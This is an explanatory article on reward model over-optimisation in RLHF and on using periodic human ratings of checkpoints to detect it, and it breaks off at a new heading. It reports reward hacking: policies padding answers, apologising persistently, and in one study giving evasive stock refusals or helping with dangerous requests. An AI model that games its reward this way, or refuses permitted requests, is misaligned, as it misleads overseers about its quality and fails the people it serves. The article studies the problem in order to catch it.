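# Periodic human evaluation during RLHF training as a check on reward model over-optimisation

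## What is reward model over-optimisation, and why do the training curves not show it?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains language models on people's preferences. It suits tasks where nobody can write a formula for a good answer but most people can say which of two answers they like better. Training generates far more outputs than people could read, so developers first train a reward model to predict which outputs people would prefer. They then train the language model, called the policy, to score well with the reward model. Reward model over-optimisation occurs when the score keeps rising but people start to like the outputs less.

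RLHF became widely known through ChatGPT and is now one of several training stages. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) lists it alongside instruction tuning and a newer method in which a program checks answers, for example in mathematics. RLHF is used to train qualities that programs can't easily check, such as style and helpfulness.

One possible safeguard is to have people rate samples of the policy's outputs at intervals during training. Whether this is worth the money depends on how the reward model's score becomes wrong and how much of the error the training curves engineers already watch would show.

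### RLHF step by step

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) used RLHF to train models to summarise Reddit posts, and its procedure is still a good guide to how the method works.

The team started with a language model that could already predict text and trained it further on summaries that people had written. This step, called supervised fine-tuning, produced the initial model. People then read posts, each with two summaries, and chose the better summary. The team released 64,832 of these comparisons.

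The third step turns the choices into a reward model. The team took the fine-tuned model and added a final layer that outputs a single number, the score. Training then adjusts the reward model to make this loss small:

loss = −log σ( r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) )

Here x is the prompt, y₁ is the output the person chose, y₂ is the output the person rejected, and r is the score. The logistic function, σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), turns any number into a probability. After training, applying σ to one output's score minus another's also gives the predicted probability that a person prefers the first output. This probability is 50% when the scores are equal, 73% when the first output's score is 1 higher, and 88% when it is 2 higher. The loss is 0.13 when the chosen output scores 2 higher than the rejected one and 2.13 when it scores 2 lower, and training corrects the reward model much more strongly in the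 second case.

This rule uses only the differences between scores, so adding 10 to every score changes no predictions. A reward of 3 on a chart is therefore meaningless until someone fixes the zero point. Stiennon and colleagues set zero at the average score of the human-written summaries.

The last step is policy optimisation. The policy generates outputs, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring outputs more probable. The full reward has a second term:

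R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log[ π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) ]

In this formula, π(y|x) is the probability the policy gives to output y, and π₀(y|x) is the probability the initial model gives to it. If training has made an output much more probable, the second term reduces its reward, and β controls the size of the reduction. Stiennon and colleagues wrote that the term discourages the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of answer and keeps the outputs close to those on which the reward model was trained.

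The average of that log ratio, over outputs sampled from the policy, is the KL divergence between the policy and the initial model:

KL = average of log[ π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) ], with y sampled from π

KL is zero when the two models behave identically, and it is measured in nats because it uses the natural logarithm. At 9 nats, a typical output is about 8,000 times as probable under the policy as under the initial model. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) use the square root of KL, because KL behaves like a squared distance. They call this square root d, so 9 nats gives d = 3. In their runs without a KL penalty, KL grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps, so d grew at a fairly steady rate. Lambert reports that most RLHF implementations still use the penalty in 2026.

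### How the score and the quality part

A reward model can be accurate on average and still misjudge some kinds of output. Stiennon and colleagues tested theirs on summaries that people had improved with small edits. Their larger reward model preferred the improved version 82.8% of the time, almost the same as a separate group of human evaluators at 84.1%. But when the edits made the summary shorter, the model preferred the improved version only 62.6% of the time, against 76.4% for people. The model was biased towards longer summaries, which can't be seen from the overall figure.

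A bias like this does little harm on ordinary outputs. It matters more under policy optimisation, which searches for whatever raises the score, because lengthening an answer is easier than improving it. Gao and colleagues give a hypothetical example in which longer answers really are better throughout the reward model's training data. The reward model would then learn to score longer answers higher, even at lengths it never saw in training. Once the policy's answers grow past those in the training data, the score keeps rising even though the extra length no longer makes them better. Gao and colleagues also mention seeing optimised policies give very long answers where a short one would have been preferable.

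The reward model's predictions can get worse even if the reward model does not change, because training changes the outputs it has to score. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes the error as "decision-dependent" because each update to the policy alters where the reward model has to extrapolate. A good test result for the reward model is therefore weak reassurance, since the test normally uses comparisons from the old range of outputs, which the policy is moving away from.

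It might seem that ordinary noise in the scores would be enough to explain over-optimisation. It isn't, and Gao and colleagues have a short argument for why. Let the score equal true quality plus independent noise, with both normally distributed. Selecting outputs for a high score then selects partly for quality and partly for lucky noise, and the expected gain in quality is

quality gain = score gain × Var(quality) / ( Var(quality) + Var(noise) )

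If the two variances are equal, half of every apparent gain is real, so quality still rises whenever the score does. This effect therefore can't explain a fall in quality, which Gao and colleagues attribute mostly to the reward model's failure outside its training range. They found such a fall in simulated experiments where a larger reward model stood in for human judgement, and Stiennon and colleagues had already found one with human labellers.

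Goodhart's law states the general point: when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure.

Lambert distinguishes over-optimisation from overfitting, though people often confuse the two and the early literature used the words loosely (Stiennon and colleagues used both for the same result). A model that overfits does well on the examples it trained on and badly on new examples of the same task. A policy that over-optimises earns higher scores on new prompts as well as old ones, but the scores no longer reflect what people want. Testing on held-out examples is the standard defence against overfitting, but it will not expose over-optimisation if the same reward model grades the answers, because it will grade the padded answers highly on held-out prompts too.

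The KL penalty doesn't rule out over-optimisation either, because it measures only how far the policy has moved from the initial model, not whether its answers have improved. With β = 0.05, the default in a widely used training library, the penalty subtracts an average of 0.45 from the reward of a policy at 9 nats. If padding its answers adds 1 to the score, the policy still gains by padding. Gao and colleagues found that a KL penalty acted like stopping the run early and gave no better true quality at a given KL, though they warned that this result could be sensitive to their training settings.

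### What the engineers see

The *PPO Trainer* documentation from Hugging Face, which maintains the training library just mentioned, lists the metrics a team sees during a run. The trainer uses proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the algorithm Stiennon and colleagues used. It logs the average reward score, the KL divergence from the initial model, and two losses, one for the policy update and one for a helper model that predicts future reward. According to the documentation, the reward after the KL penalty "should keep going up" if training works as intended.

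Suppose a company trains an assistant to answer customers' questions (the numbers here are invented). The answers in its comparison data are 50 to 200 words long, and the longer ones usually won because they contained more of what the customer needed. The policy's answers become fuller and clearer during the first 1,000 steps, but after that they mostly become longer. By step 2,000, the average answer is 400 words long, restates the question, makes each point twice and ends with a summary.

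| Step | Average score | KL (nats) | Helper model's loss | Predicted win rate against the initial model | Win rate when people judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0 | 0 | 0.60 | 50% | 50% |
| 1,000 | 1.0 | 4 | 0.30 | 73% | 66% |
| 2,000 | 2.0 | 9 | 0.20 | 88% | 41% |

The win rate is the share of comparisons in which the judge prefers the policy's answer. The predicted column shows the result of applying the logistic rule to the average score. The run looks like a success if the last column is left out.

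None of the three curves shows the problem. The reward curve cannot, because the fault is in the reward itself. The helper model's loss falls when rewards become easier to predict, and padded answers that reliably score well are easy to predict. KL rises in good runs and bad ones, and no known value marks the point where quality starts to fall. Gao and colleagues note that a policy can drift a long way in directions that affect neither the score nor the quality, while a small, well-aimed change can alter its behaviour a great deal while adding little KL. Engineers do watch for a very large KL, which Lambert says can indicate a bug or a broken model, but an assistant that pads its answers isn't broken in that sense.

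*Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* (Zheng, Dou and colleagues, 2023) describes a real run of this kind, in which a 7-billion-parameter Chinese-language model was trained with a plain version of PPO. The training loss converged stably and the reward rose, but neither human evaluators nor GPT-4 found that the higher rewards meant better behaviour. KL and answer length also changed sharply, so training curves can contain clues. But the team identified those signals by comparing good policies with bad ones, so someone has to know which policies are good before they can interpret a jump in KL.

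Over-optimisation still occurs in models newer than those of 2023. In *Better Call Reward* (2026), a study of legal reasoning models, the training reward climbed from −0.5 to +1.7 over about 15,000 reward calls, while the study's measure of true reward stayed near zero. Answers grew by 87 words on average, and many ran into the length limit. This resembles the invented assistant, except that the assistant's quality fell instead of staying flat. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026), a survey, describes exploiting writing style, especially length, as the most common form of the problem.

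*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a stranger exploit. The reward model had learned to score apologies highly. The policy began to apologise persistently, rewards inflated, and the training run collapsed.

Over-optimisation can happen without a learned reward model. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) found that score and quality also diverged when the reward came from grading against written criteria. In *What Broke & Why*, Verma (2026) describes a project where programs did the checking, and the reward rose for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell. Verma had correct answers to compare against, but a team that trains for helpfulness or tone usually has none and has to ask people to judge quality.

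Few teams seem to run human evaluations during training. *Evaluation Blindness* (Bajaj, 2026) argues that this is what RLHF lacks, and that without human preference evaluation alongside training, over-optimisation goes unnoticed until someone reviews the finished model. The paper does not survey what teams do, but its argument fits what the standard software records. The score, the KL and the losses are all computed from models' outputs. Unless the team has since collected new comparisons and retrained the reward model, the only human judgement behind these metrics is the original set of comparisons, which people made before training changed the policy.

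Teams already save checkpoints, copies of the policy at successive points in training, and Hugging Face's software periodically logs sample outputs with their scores. Can people who read such samples detect over-optimisation that the training curves don't show, and how soon?

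## How is a human check carried out during training?

A human check measures how often people prefer the policy's answers to those of a reference model, and how often the reward model predicts that they will, using the same outputs. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes the basic design, which comes from work on an early assistant at the AI company Anthropic. The team saves the policy at several points in training, has crowdworkers judge these checkpoints against each other and the initial model, and compares the results with the reward model's scores. The paper calls this test rigorous, but slow and expensive.

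### Preparing the pairs

The team first saves a checkpoint and draws prompts that the policy has not trained on, as Zheng and colleagues did when they had people compare RLHF models with supervised ones. Evaluation prompts can still enter the training data through public datasets. Lambert describes how the Tülu 3 developers searched for matching eight-word sequences and found prompts from popular tests in popular open training sets. An online course chapter, walkinglabs' *8.6 Evaluation*, recommends a fixed core of prompts, which keeps checks comparable, and a second set that grows whenever someone finds a new failure. The second set helps catch old faults, but counting it in the win rate would distort the result because its prompts aren't a random sample.

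The policy and the reference model then answer each prompt with the same settings, including temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks each word. Stiennon and colleagues sampled all their models at temperature 0, where a model always picks the most probable word. Bai and colleagues stopped using top-p sampling, which excludes unlikely words, because their RLHF models gave better answers without it. Either choice can work if the team uses it consistently.

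A change in settings between checks can be mistaken for a change in the model's quality. In *LLAMA 2*, Touvron, Martin and colleagues (2023) compared Meta's Llama 2-Chat with ChatGPT and gave both models a system prompt (standing instructions placed before the user's message). When they removed ChatGPT's system prompt, Llama 2-Chat's win rate rose from 36% to 44%, although neither model had changed. Length limits also matter, since a limit shorter than the one used in training could cut off the padding that the check is supposed to catch.

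Raters compare each of the policy's answers with the initial model's answer and, separately, with the previous checkpoint's. The initial model never changes, so comparisons with it put every check on the same scale. These comparisons become less informative once the policy wins almost all of them.

Comparing each checkpoint with the previous one shows the effect of the latest stretch of training, but the two models are often so alike that raters struggle to choose. Touvron and colleagues found that their raters agreed least when two models were closely matched. Small losses can also add up unnoticed. Suppose five checkpoints in a row each win 48% of comparisons with the one before. With 400 pairs per check, the team couldn't distinguish any of these results from 50%. Yet if preferences combine as the logistic rule assumes, the fifth checkpoint would win only 40% of comparisons with the checkpoint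 that came just before the first.

Stiennon and colleagues used human-written summaries as their fixed reference. This works for tasks where people have already written good answers.

### Collecting the ratings

Raters see the prompt and both answers, without the models' names and in random order. The order matters even for people. In *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024), raters favoured the second response by 5.1%, although stronger models may have written more of the second responses. *DARC* (2026) describes a protocol that randomises the order separately for each rater. Even without names, raters may soon learn to recognise a policy by its habits, such as ending every answer with a summary.

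Touvron and colleagues asked raters which of two answers was better, meaning helpful while also safe and honest. Raters replied on a seven-point scale from one answer being much better, through "about the same", to the other being much better. Three people rated each pair, and using five raters in earlier trials had not significantly changed the results.

Raters' standards can shift over the weeks of a training run. To detect this, Stiennon and colleagues included comparisons between the initial model's summaries and human-written ones in most batches. Both sources stayed the same, so a change in the results would mean that the raters had changed. The results stayed roughly constant.

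*Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) reports a more recent comparison, in which three non-expert annotators judged responses to 150 prompts from a 7-billion-parameter model before and after training, without knowing which was which. This covered only the start and end of training, but a team could do the same with any checkpoint.

### Computing the win rate and the prediction gap

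If a tie counts as half a win, as walkinglabs recommends, the win rate is

W = (wins + ½ × ties) / (wins + losses + ties)

In an invented example, people judge 400 pairs, and the policy wins 254, ties 60 and loses 86. If each tie counts as half a win, the policy's win rate is (254 + 30) / 400, or 71%.

The team then scores the same 400 pairs with the reward model. The predicted win rate P is the average of the probabilities that the logistic rule gives for the individual pairs:

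P = average of σ( r(x, y) − r(x, y_ref) )

prediction gap = P − W

Here y is the policy's answer and y_ref is the reference model's. If P is 80%, the prediction gap is 9 points. The standard error of the human win rate is approximately

√( W(1 − W) / n ) = √( 0.71 × 0.29 / 400 ) ≈ 0.023

or 2.3 points. The gap is about four standard errors, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation.

This calculation treats the 400 judgements as independent, but they rarely are, because one person may consistently prefer longer answers. *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), in which students compared stories, found that judgements varied more between annotators than between story pairs in 12 of 18 analyses. If ten people judged 40 pairs each, and differences between people accounted for 5% of the variation, the standard error would be about 3.9 points and the gap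 would be only a little over two standard errors.

The logistic function has to be applied to each pair's score difference before averaging. If the scores differ by 4 in half the pairs and by 0 in the other half, the average of the individual probabilities is 74%. Averaging the score differences first and applying the logistic function once gives 88%, which would create a gap of 14 points even if every one of the reward model's predictions was accurate.

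Dropping ties can hide part of the gap between the predicted and human win rates. Bai and colleagues threw out comparisons where the worker was unsure, and *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) left ties out of its charts and counted a win only when raters called an answer "better" or "much better". Dropping the 60 ties in the example would raise the human win rate to 75%. The gap would shrink from 9 points to 5 unless the team also recalculated the prediction on the remaining 340 pairs.

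People and the reward model must judge the same pairs because a policy can be much better than the reference on some prompts and barely better on others. The scores that Bai and colleagues recorded during training came from existing conversations to which the policy added one reply, whereas their crowdworkers held whole conversations with the models under test, so those models had also written the earlier turns. When Bai and colleagues scored the crowdworkers' conversations, they found that this difference in material explained a significant part of the apparent gap between the reward model's scores and people's ratings. A team that compares the training reward curve directly with people's ratings could therefore blame the reward model for a difference between two sets of prompts.

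A gap of 9 points means that the reward model overrates the policy relative to the initial model. It doesn't show that the policy is getting worse, since people still prefer its answers 71% of the time. To show a decline, the team needs the comparison with the previous checkpoint, or a series of checks in which the human win rate falls as the predicted win rate rises.

Careless rating can also produce a gap. If 30% of the judgements were no better than coin tosses, a true win rate of 80% would be measured as 71%. Stiennon and colleagues took 10–20% of each labeller's questions from a shared pool to measure how often labellers agreed. A sudden drop in agreement would be a reason to question the ratings before concluding that the reward model is at fault.

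### Putting many checkpoints on one scale

After several checks, a team has win rates for many pairs of checkpoints, and some checkpoints have never met. Elo scores, which come from chess, combine all these results. If checkpoints A and B have Elo scores E_A and E_B, the probability that a person prefers A's answer is

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / ( 1 + 10^((E_B − E_A)/400) )

Bai and colleagues found the scores by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the values that make the observed results most probable. If A won N_A comparisons and B won N_B, the log-likelihood for that pair is

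log L = −N_A log(1 + e^(r_B − r_A)) − N_B log(1 + e^(r_A − r_B))

where r = E × ln(10)/400, or roughly E/174. The team adds up this quantity over all the pairs of checkpoints that people compared and finds the Elo scores that make the total as large as possible. Only differences count, so the initial model can sit at zero.

With only two models, the difference in their Elo scores is 400 × log₁₀(N_A / N_B), where N_A and N_B are the numbers of comparisons won by models A and B. A 71% win rate is a lead of about 156 Elo points, and an 80% win rate is a lead of about 241. One unit of reward score corresponds to about 174 Elo points, so the team can plot the human results and the reward model's predictions on the same chart.

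*How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) put 13 models on Chatbot Arena, a public site where users vote between two models and see their names only afterwards. It collected 12,190 votes, an average of only 190 per pair of models, and fitted the scores with the Bradley-Terry model, which has the same mathematical form as Elo.

A single scale assumes that differences in preference add up, and they may not. Bai and colleagues give the example of three models where the first scores 2 above the second and the second 2 above the third. The scale then puts the first 4 above the third, which implies that people prefer it 98% of the time, but Bai and colleagues expect the real preference to be weaker. This is a good reason to keep comparing each checkpoint directly with the initial model.

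### Comparisons, rating scales and free reading

Besides comparing answers blind, reviewers can grade each answer separately, or experts can read transcripts without a set question to answer.

| Format | What it can find | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Blind comparison | Small differences, and a win rate to set against the prediction | Faults that both answers share, and the reason for a preference |
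| Rating scale | Which quality has fallen, and whether both answers are poor | Small differences between answers with the same grade |
| Free reading by experts | Faults that nobody thought to ask about | How common a fault is |

Comparisons are good at detecting small differences. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, annotators consistently preferred one response in 45.5% of the pairs where both had the same helpfulness grade on a five-point scale. But a comparison reveals little about how good either response is. *Which Prompts Make The Difference?* (2023) let annotators answer "both good" or "both bad" and counted either as a tie. A team running checks would do better to record the two separately, because a policy that ties when both responses are bad needs attention.

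A rating scale can tie grades to specific faults. Under Stiennon and colleagues' instructions, a summary that mentioned anything absent from the original post could score at most 5 out of 7 for accuracy, however well it read. Grades don't convert directly into a prediction gap, because the reward model's score has no natural zero. Evaluators can still use grades to check whether higher reward model scores go with better answers, as Touvron and colleagues did with seven-point ratings. The *DARC* protocol collects both grades and comparisons.

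Free reading is best for finding patterns that appear only across many answers. Bai and colleagues noticed that many of their earlier policies gave the same exaggerated replies to sensitive questions, such as recommending therapy to anyone who expressed any displeasure. A rater who sees only one pair might take such a reply for caution. Touvron and colleagues found by reading outputs that one version of their model had become worse at writing rhymes.

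walkinglabs suggests reading the answers with the highest reward scores, the largest gains in score, unusual growth in length or the most repeated phrases. Reviewers will find more faults this way than in a random sample, but they can't use the count to estimate how often the policy makes them. They can turn what they find into a question for the next round of ratings.

### Keeping the check separate from training and from the final evaluation

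People also compare outputs to produce training data for the reward model, but that data should teach the model as much as possible, so a team may choose unusual or difficult pairs and collect only one label for each. A check needs a random sample and the same conditions each time.

One round of labelling can both evaluate the model and provide training data for the reward model. Touvron and colleagues sampled answers from both the new model and the previous one in the next round of data collection, which gave them a comparison "for free". Bai and colleagues also added their model comparisons to the training data. This saves money and gives the reward model examples of the outputs that its existing training data covers least.

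The team must calculate the prediction gap before it trains on the pairs, and it can't reuse them for a later check. A reward model trained on people's choices will predict those choices better, so the gap on the old pairs will shrink even if the model still misjudges similar answers. The policy may also train on the prompts, since many teams, including Bai and colleagues, have taken prompts for reinforcement learning from their comparison data. The safest arrangement is to keep the fixed core of prompts out of training permanently and use only the rest for training.

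Developers can adapt to a test as well, by adjusting their methods until the results on familiar prompts improve. Meta did not let the teams training Llama 3 see the prompts for its human evaluations.

Another reason to use separate prompts for the final evaluation is that if a team tests ten checkpoints and keeps the one with the highest win rate, part of that checkpoint's lead is probably due to luck. Stiennon and colleagues used 1,913 posts to choose between models during development and excluded them from their final results.

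*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) advises using human evaluation only to select the final model, because it is too slow and expensive to use during training. A team that follows this advice but saves its checkpoints can still have people rate them afterwards to find where quality peaked, but it will already have spent compute on all the training after the peak.

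## What have people found when they rated checkpoints?

In most of the published cases, human ratings showed that the reward model was overrating the policy. In a few, the human ratings also fell while the reward model's score kept rising. But there are few cases, and the most detailed date from 2020 to 2023. Some teams had people rate checkpoints from a single run. Others had them rate the finished policies from several runs with different amounts of optimisation, which doesn't show how any one run developed.

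### Quality that rose and then fell

Stiennon and colleagues found the clearest fall in human ratings in their 2020 summarisation project. They trained several policies against the same reward model, each with a different KL penalty. A smaller penalty lets the policy move further from the initial model. Labellers judged each policy's summaries against the human-written ones, and the team compared these judgements with the reward model's predictions.

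Light optimisation against the reward model improved the summaries. With further optimisation, people's preferences diverged from the reward model's predictions, and eventually the two became anti-correlated, so policies with higher scores tended to produce worse summaries.

The sweep went up to a KL divergence of 250 nats, or a d of about 16. Policies that the team trained against this reward model with penalties of 0.10, 0.07 and 0.05 reached 3.8, 9.4 and 19 nats, respectively. The project's two final models were at 18 and 14 nats, so the worst policy in the sweep had a much higher KL divergence than any model the team meant to use.

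By 250 nats the policy no longer wrote normal English. In one human-written summary, a 28-year-old man in San Jose would like to learn gymnastics. In the policy's version he "stubbornly postponees" the hobby, and the text ends with swearing at an unexplained "policy" and a plea for it to change. All eight published examples contain three question marks in a row, the phrase "negatively effecting" and the word "pls", whether the post is about a landlord, a roommate or a girlfriend. Stiennon and colleagues noted that the summaries still conveyed the rough gist of the posts. Anyone who read two or three would know something had gone wrong. The problem is harder to detect earlier in the decline, when the summaries still read normally.

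The reward model in this experiment was an early one with 1.3 billion parameters, trained on about three quarters of the comparisons the project eventually collected. The most heavily optimised policy in its training data was at only 3.2 nats, so at 250 nats the reward model was scoring text unlike anything it had learned from. The final reward models also trained on comparisons of summaries from policies optimised against the early one, and we can't tell from the sweep where those later models would have failed.

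Each point in the sweep is also the end of a separate run. A policy halfway through a run with a weak penalty may differ from one at the end of a run with a strong penalty, even at the same KL. Gao and colleagues found that a KL penalty acts much like early stopping, which suggests that the two policies might be similar, but they used simulated judgements.

Stiennon and colleagues also tested a method that optimises without any training. In best-of-N sampling, the initial model writes N summaries and the reward model picks the one with the highest score. At the same average reward, labellers judged summaries from best-of-N and PPO to be of similar quality, but the PPO policy had moved further from the initial model. The KL divergence of best-of-N is

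KL = log N − (N − 1)/N

so even N = 2,048, the largest value the team tried, gives only 6.6 nats. A team therefore can't take a KL at which quality fell under one method and use it as a warning level for another.

Three years later, Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023) found in *AlpacaFarm* that human preference for a general assistant's answers rose and then fell with further optimisation. They trained a reward model on human comparisons and optimised a 7-billion-parameter model against it. They varied the number of PPO steps, which is closer to rating checkpoints than the KL sweep was. They also varied the number of samples in best-of-N and in a related method that trains the model on its own best-scoring answers. Crowdworkers compared the resulting answers with those from Davinci003, an OpenAI model, on 805 instructions.

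As the reward increased, win rates rose and then fell. The best PPO policy won 55% of comparisons, against 44% for the initial model, with standard errors of about 1.7 points, so optimisation was worth doing if it stopped in time. The instructions were fairly simple single requests, and Dubois and colleagues noted that their raters seemed to favour longer outputs.

The fall disappeared when Dubois and colleagues used a single GPT-4 prompt instead of people, both to produce the training comparisons and to judge the policies. They suspect that inconsistency between and within annotators makes the reward model worse and so easier to over-optimise. One annotation differed from the majority of three others 35% of the time when people annotated and 10% of the time when GPT-4 did. But because the experiment changed the training data and the judge together, we can't tell from it whether GPT-4's ratings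 would also have fallen for the policies that people rated.

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper on OpenAI's InstructGPT, reports a smaller sweep in which labellers graded outputs from 1 to 7 for policies trained with different KL penalties. They gave the best grades at penalties of about 0.01 to 0.02 and poor grades at both 0 and 2. A penalty of 2 leaves the policy little room to improve. The poor grades at 0 are consistent with over-optimisation, although training without a penalty could also go wrong in other ways. The team also trained policies at several learning rates and released the checkpoints with the highest human grades.

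### Gains that were real but smaller than predicted

In 2022, Bai and colleagues had crowdworkers rate checkpoints from the same run. The workers talked to two versions of a 52-billion-parameter assistant at once and chose the more helpful reply at each turn. The team converted these choices into Elo scores, with the initial model at zero.

Human raters found that Bai and colleagues' assistant improved significantly during training, but by much less than the reward score predicted. It improved even though the KL penalty was extremely weak. With β = 0.001, the penalty subtracts only 0.1 from the reward of a policy at 100 nats, and Bai and colleagues thought it might be unnecessary. However, they capped replies at 128 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word), which left little room for padding. Without the cap, the results might have been worse.

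Bai and colleagues considered three explanations for the gap between the predicted and actual gains:

- The reward score came from a different set of conversations from the ones people judged.
- Preferences may not add up neatly along a single scale.
- The reward model really did overrate the policy's replies.

Only the third would mean that the policy had exploited the reward model. To tell them apart, the team calculated the checkpoints' Elo scores in four ways.

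| Measurement | Material | Source of the Elo scores |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction during training | Existing conversations, to which the policy adds one reply | Average reward score |
| Rescored conversations | The crowdworkers' conversations | Average reward score |
| Reward model's choices | The crowdworkers' conversations | Win counts, with the higher-scoring reply always winning |
| People's choices | The crowdworkers' conversations | Win counts from the crowdworkers |

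The first and second measurements differ only in their material, which accounts for a significant part of the gap. Replacing average scores with the reward model's choices made little further difference. The last two measurements use the same pairs of replies and differ only in who chooses the winner, so the gap between them is the best evidence that the reward model misjudged the policy.

Even this remaining gap could overstate the error, because counting the higher-scoring reply as a certain winner ignores how close the scores were. Suppose the policy's reply scores 1 higher in 80% of pairs and 1 lower in the other 20% (these numbers are invented). If the scores are accurate, people will prefer the policy's reply 64% of the time, a lead of about 99 Elo points. Counting the higher-scoring reply as the winner would give the policy an 80% win rate and a lead of 241 points, even though the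 scores are accurate. The prediction gap defined earlier avoids this problem by averaging the predicted probabilities across pairs.

Bai and colleagues' result is therefore weaker evidence of proxy exploitation than the full gap suggests. People also still preferred the trained assistant to the initial one.

A further experiment by Bai and colleagues suggests that the reward model's training data had limited how good the policy could become. They trained two reward models on equal amounts of data, one using only comparisons of early models' replies and the other using a mixture that included replies from later, more optimised policies. They then trained a policy against each reward model with the same settings. Crowdworkers compared checkpoints from both runs and clearly preferred the policy whose reward model was trained on the mixture.

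Meta's Llama 2-Chat project, published in July 2023, found no sign that reward model scores and human preferences diverged over five versions of the model. Three annotators graded answers to a set of helpfulness and safety prompts on a seven-point scale, and the reward models' scores matched their grades well overall. As a safeguard, the team also scored new versions with a more general reward model trained on public data. It suggested that regular updates to the models might explain the lack of divergence.

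This is reassuring about Meta's procedure, but it is weaker evidence about long runs against a fixed reward model, because Meta did not optimise very much against any single one. The team kept collecting comparisons and used its latest reward models to choose between versions. Up to the fourth version, it trained the policy only on the best of several sampled answers, and it added PPO after that. The PPO runs were short, at 200 to 400 iterations, and the team used held-out prompts to decide when to stop.

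Reward model scores can also match human grades across a whole set of answers and still be wrong about one policy. Good answers may score higher than bad ones on average while the newest policy's answers all score a little too high. Llama 2-Chat's comparison with ChatGPT shows a hint of this. GPT-4 gave the latest version a win rate above 60%, and Meta's own reward models gave it an even higher one. Human raters recorded 36% wins and 31.5% ties for the largest model, or about 52% if a tie counts as half a win. The prompts were different, so this isn't a proper prediction gap, and the earlier example of ChatGPT's system prompt showed how easily the human result could change. Still, "no divergence" shouldn't be taken to mean that people and the reward models gave the same win rate.

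### A fall caused partly by new instructions

*Constitutional AI* (2022), a later study from Anthropic, shows that human ratings can fall for reasons other than a policy getting worse at what it was trained to do. The team collected 10,274 helpfulness comparisons and 8,135 harmlessness comparisons across 24 checkpoints. Each checkpoint appeared in about 850 of the helpfulness comparisons on average.

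The harmlessness ratings of two RLHF policies declined late in training. The first policy had been trained only to be helpful, and the team thought it was probably becoming more willing to help with dangerous requests, such as how to make anthrax. This decline was real but unsurprising, because the reward model hadn't been trained to value harmlessness.

The second policy was trained to be both helpful and harmless, so its decline was more puzzling. The team suspected that it had become increasingly evasive, answering sensitive questions with stock refusals. In the earlier project, crowdworkers had judged replies only by how harmful they were, and the resulting data probably taught the reward model to give evasive replies high scores. For the new ratings, the team told crowdworkers to prefer a thoughtful reply to an evasive one if both were equally harmless, so the policy was still moving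 towards a standard that the raters no longer used.

A separate measurement supports this explanation. The team trained a model to predict how harmful people would rate a conversation, on a scale from 0 to 4. By this measure, the helpful-only policy became more harmful during training, while the helpful and harmless policy became less harmful. People could therefore rank the second policy's later replies lower without those replies being more harmful.

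The new standard was arguably better, and the ratings revealed a fault that the old reward model had encouraged. But they couldn't show when that fault began to matter under the original instructions. The team had also changed its crowdworker supplier, which is another reason to be cautious when comparing these results with the earlier ones. A team that rewrites its instructions during a run would need people to rate some old checkpoints again before it could interpret a fall in ratings.

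### What has appeared since 2025

Recent papers rarely report human ratings during a single run. The closest large example is *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026), which describes how Meta trained chat characters for Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The team made 15 successive versions, starting from Llama 3.1. For each one, it gathered new conversations and ratings, trained reward models and then updated the chat model.

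People preferred new versions to their predecessors in only 50.2% to 52.5% of comparisons. The reward model's win rates were again higher, at 53.6% to 57.6%.

The company also tested its models on real users in seven-day trials, giving each new model to a randomly chosen group. Seven of the eight models tested increased engagement. Version 12's win rate according to the reward model jumped to 70.7%, but live engagement fell. An unusually large gain in the reward score therefore deserved suspicion, though a team looking only at that score would have taken Version 12 for the project's best result.

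Engagement is an imperfect measure of quality, since people may keep talking to a character for reasons that have little to do with how good its answers are. The versions also differed in their training data and reward models, so they don't show how a single policy changed during training, as Bai and colleagues' checkpoints did. Even so, Nie and colleagues show that overrating remains a problem in a modern product used by millions of people.

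Two smaller studies collected human ratings but didn't plot them over the course of training. In *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (2025), two of the authors judged 200 comparisons drawn from all the checkpoints of a PPO run with a 2-billion-parameter model. One preferred the policy in 70.0% of cases and the other in 71.5%, close to the 68.5% from an LLM judge, GPT-5-nano. The ratings were meant to check the LLM judge, and the paper pooled them across checkpoints, which could hide any disagreement between people and GPT-5-nano that was limited to the last few checkpoints.

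In the before-and-after test from *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training*, the annotators' majority vote favoured the trained policy for 50.7% of prompts and the original model for 8.7%, and the rest were ties. The policy had clearly improved by the end of training, but the result doesn't show whether an earlier checkpoint was even better.

Cost alone doesn't explain why such studies are rare. In 2023, Dubois and colleagues paid crowdworkers $242 to judge one model on their 805 instructions, so ten checkpoints would have cost about $2,400. Longer answers and expert raters would cost more, but still little compared with the budget of a large training run. Companies may be doing this work without publishing it.

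### How common is a real decline?

The published cases can't show how often human ratings decline during RLHF training. The two clearest declines, in the summarisation sweep and in *AlpacaFarm*, appeared when researchers kept increasing optimisation to see what would happen. Product developers usually try to stop before that point or retrain the reward model along the way. When they succeed, there is no decline to observe, and nobody learns how close the run came to one.

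There is stronger evidence that reward models overrate checkpoints than that human ratings fall during training. In the summarisation sweep, Anthropic's 2022 checkpoints and Meta's chat characters, the reward model predicted more improvement than people found. Selecting for high scores also selects for outputs that the reward model scores too highly by mistake, so a modest gap between predicted and human-rated improvement is normal in a run that is still improving.

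## Do people notice the problem earlier than the reward score does?

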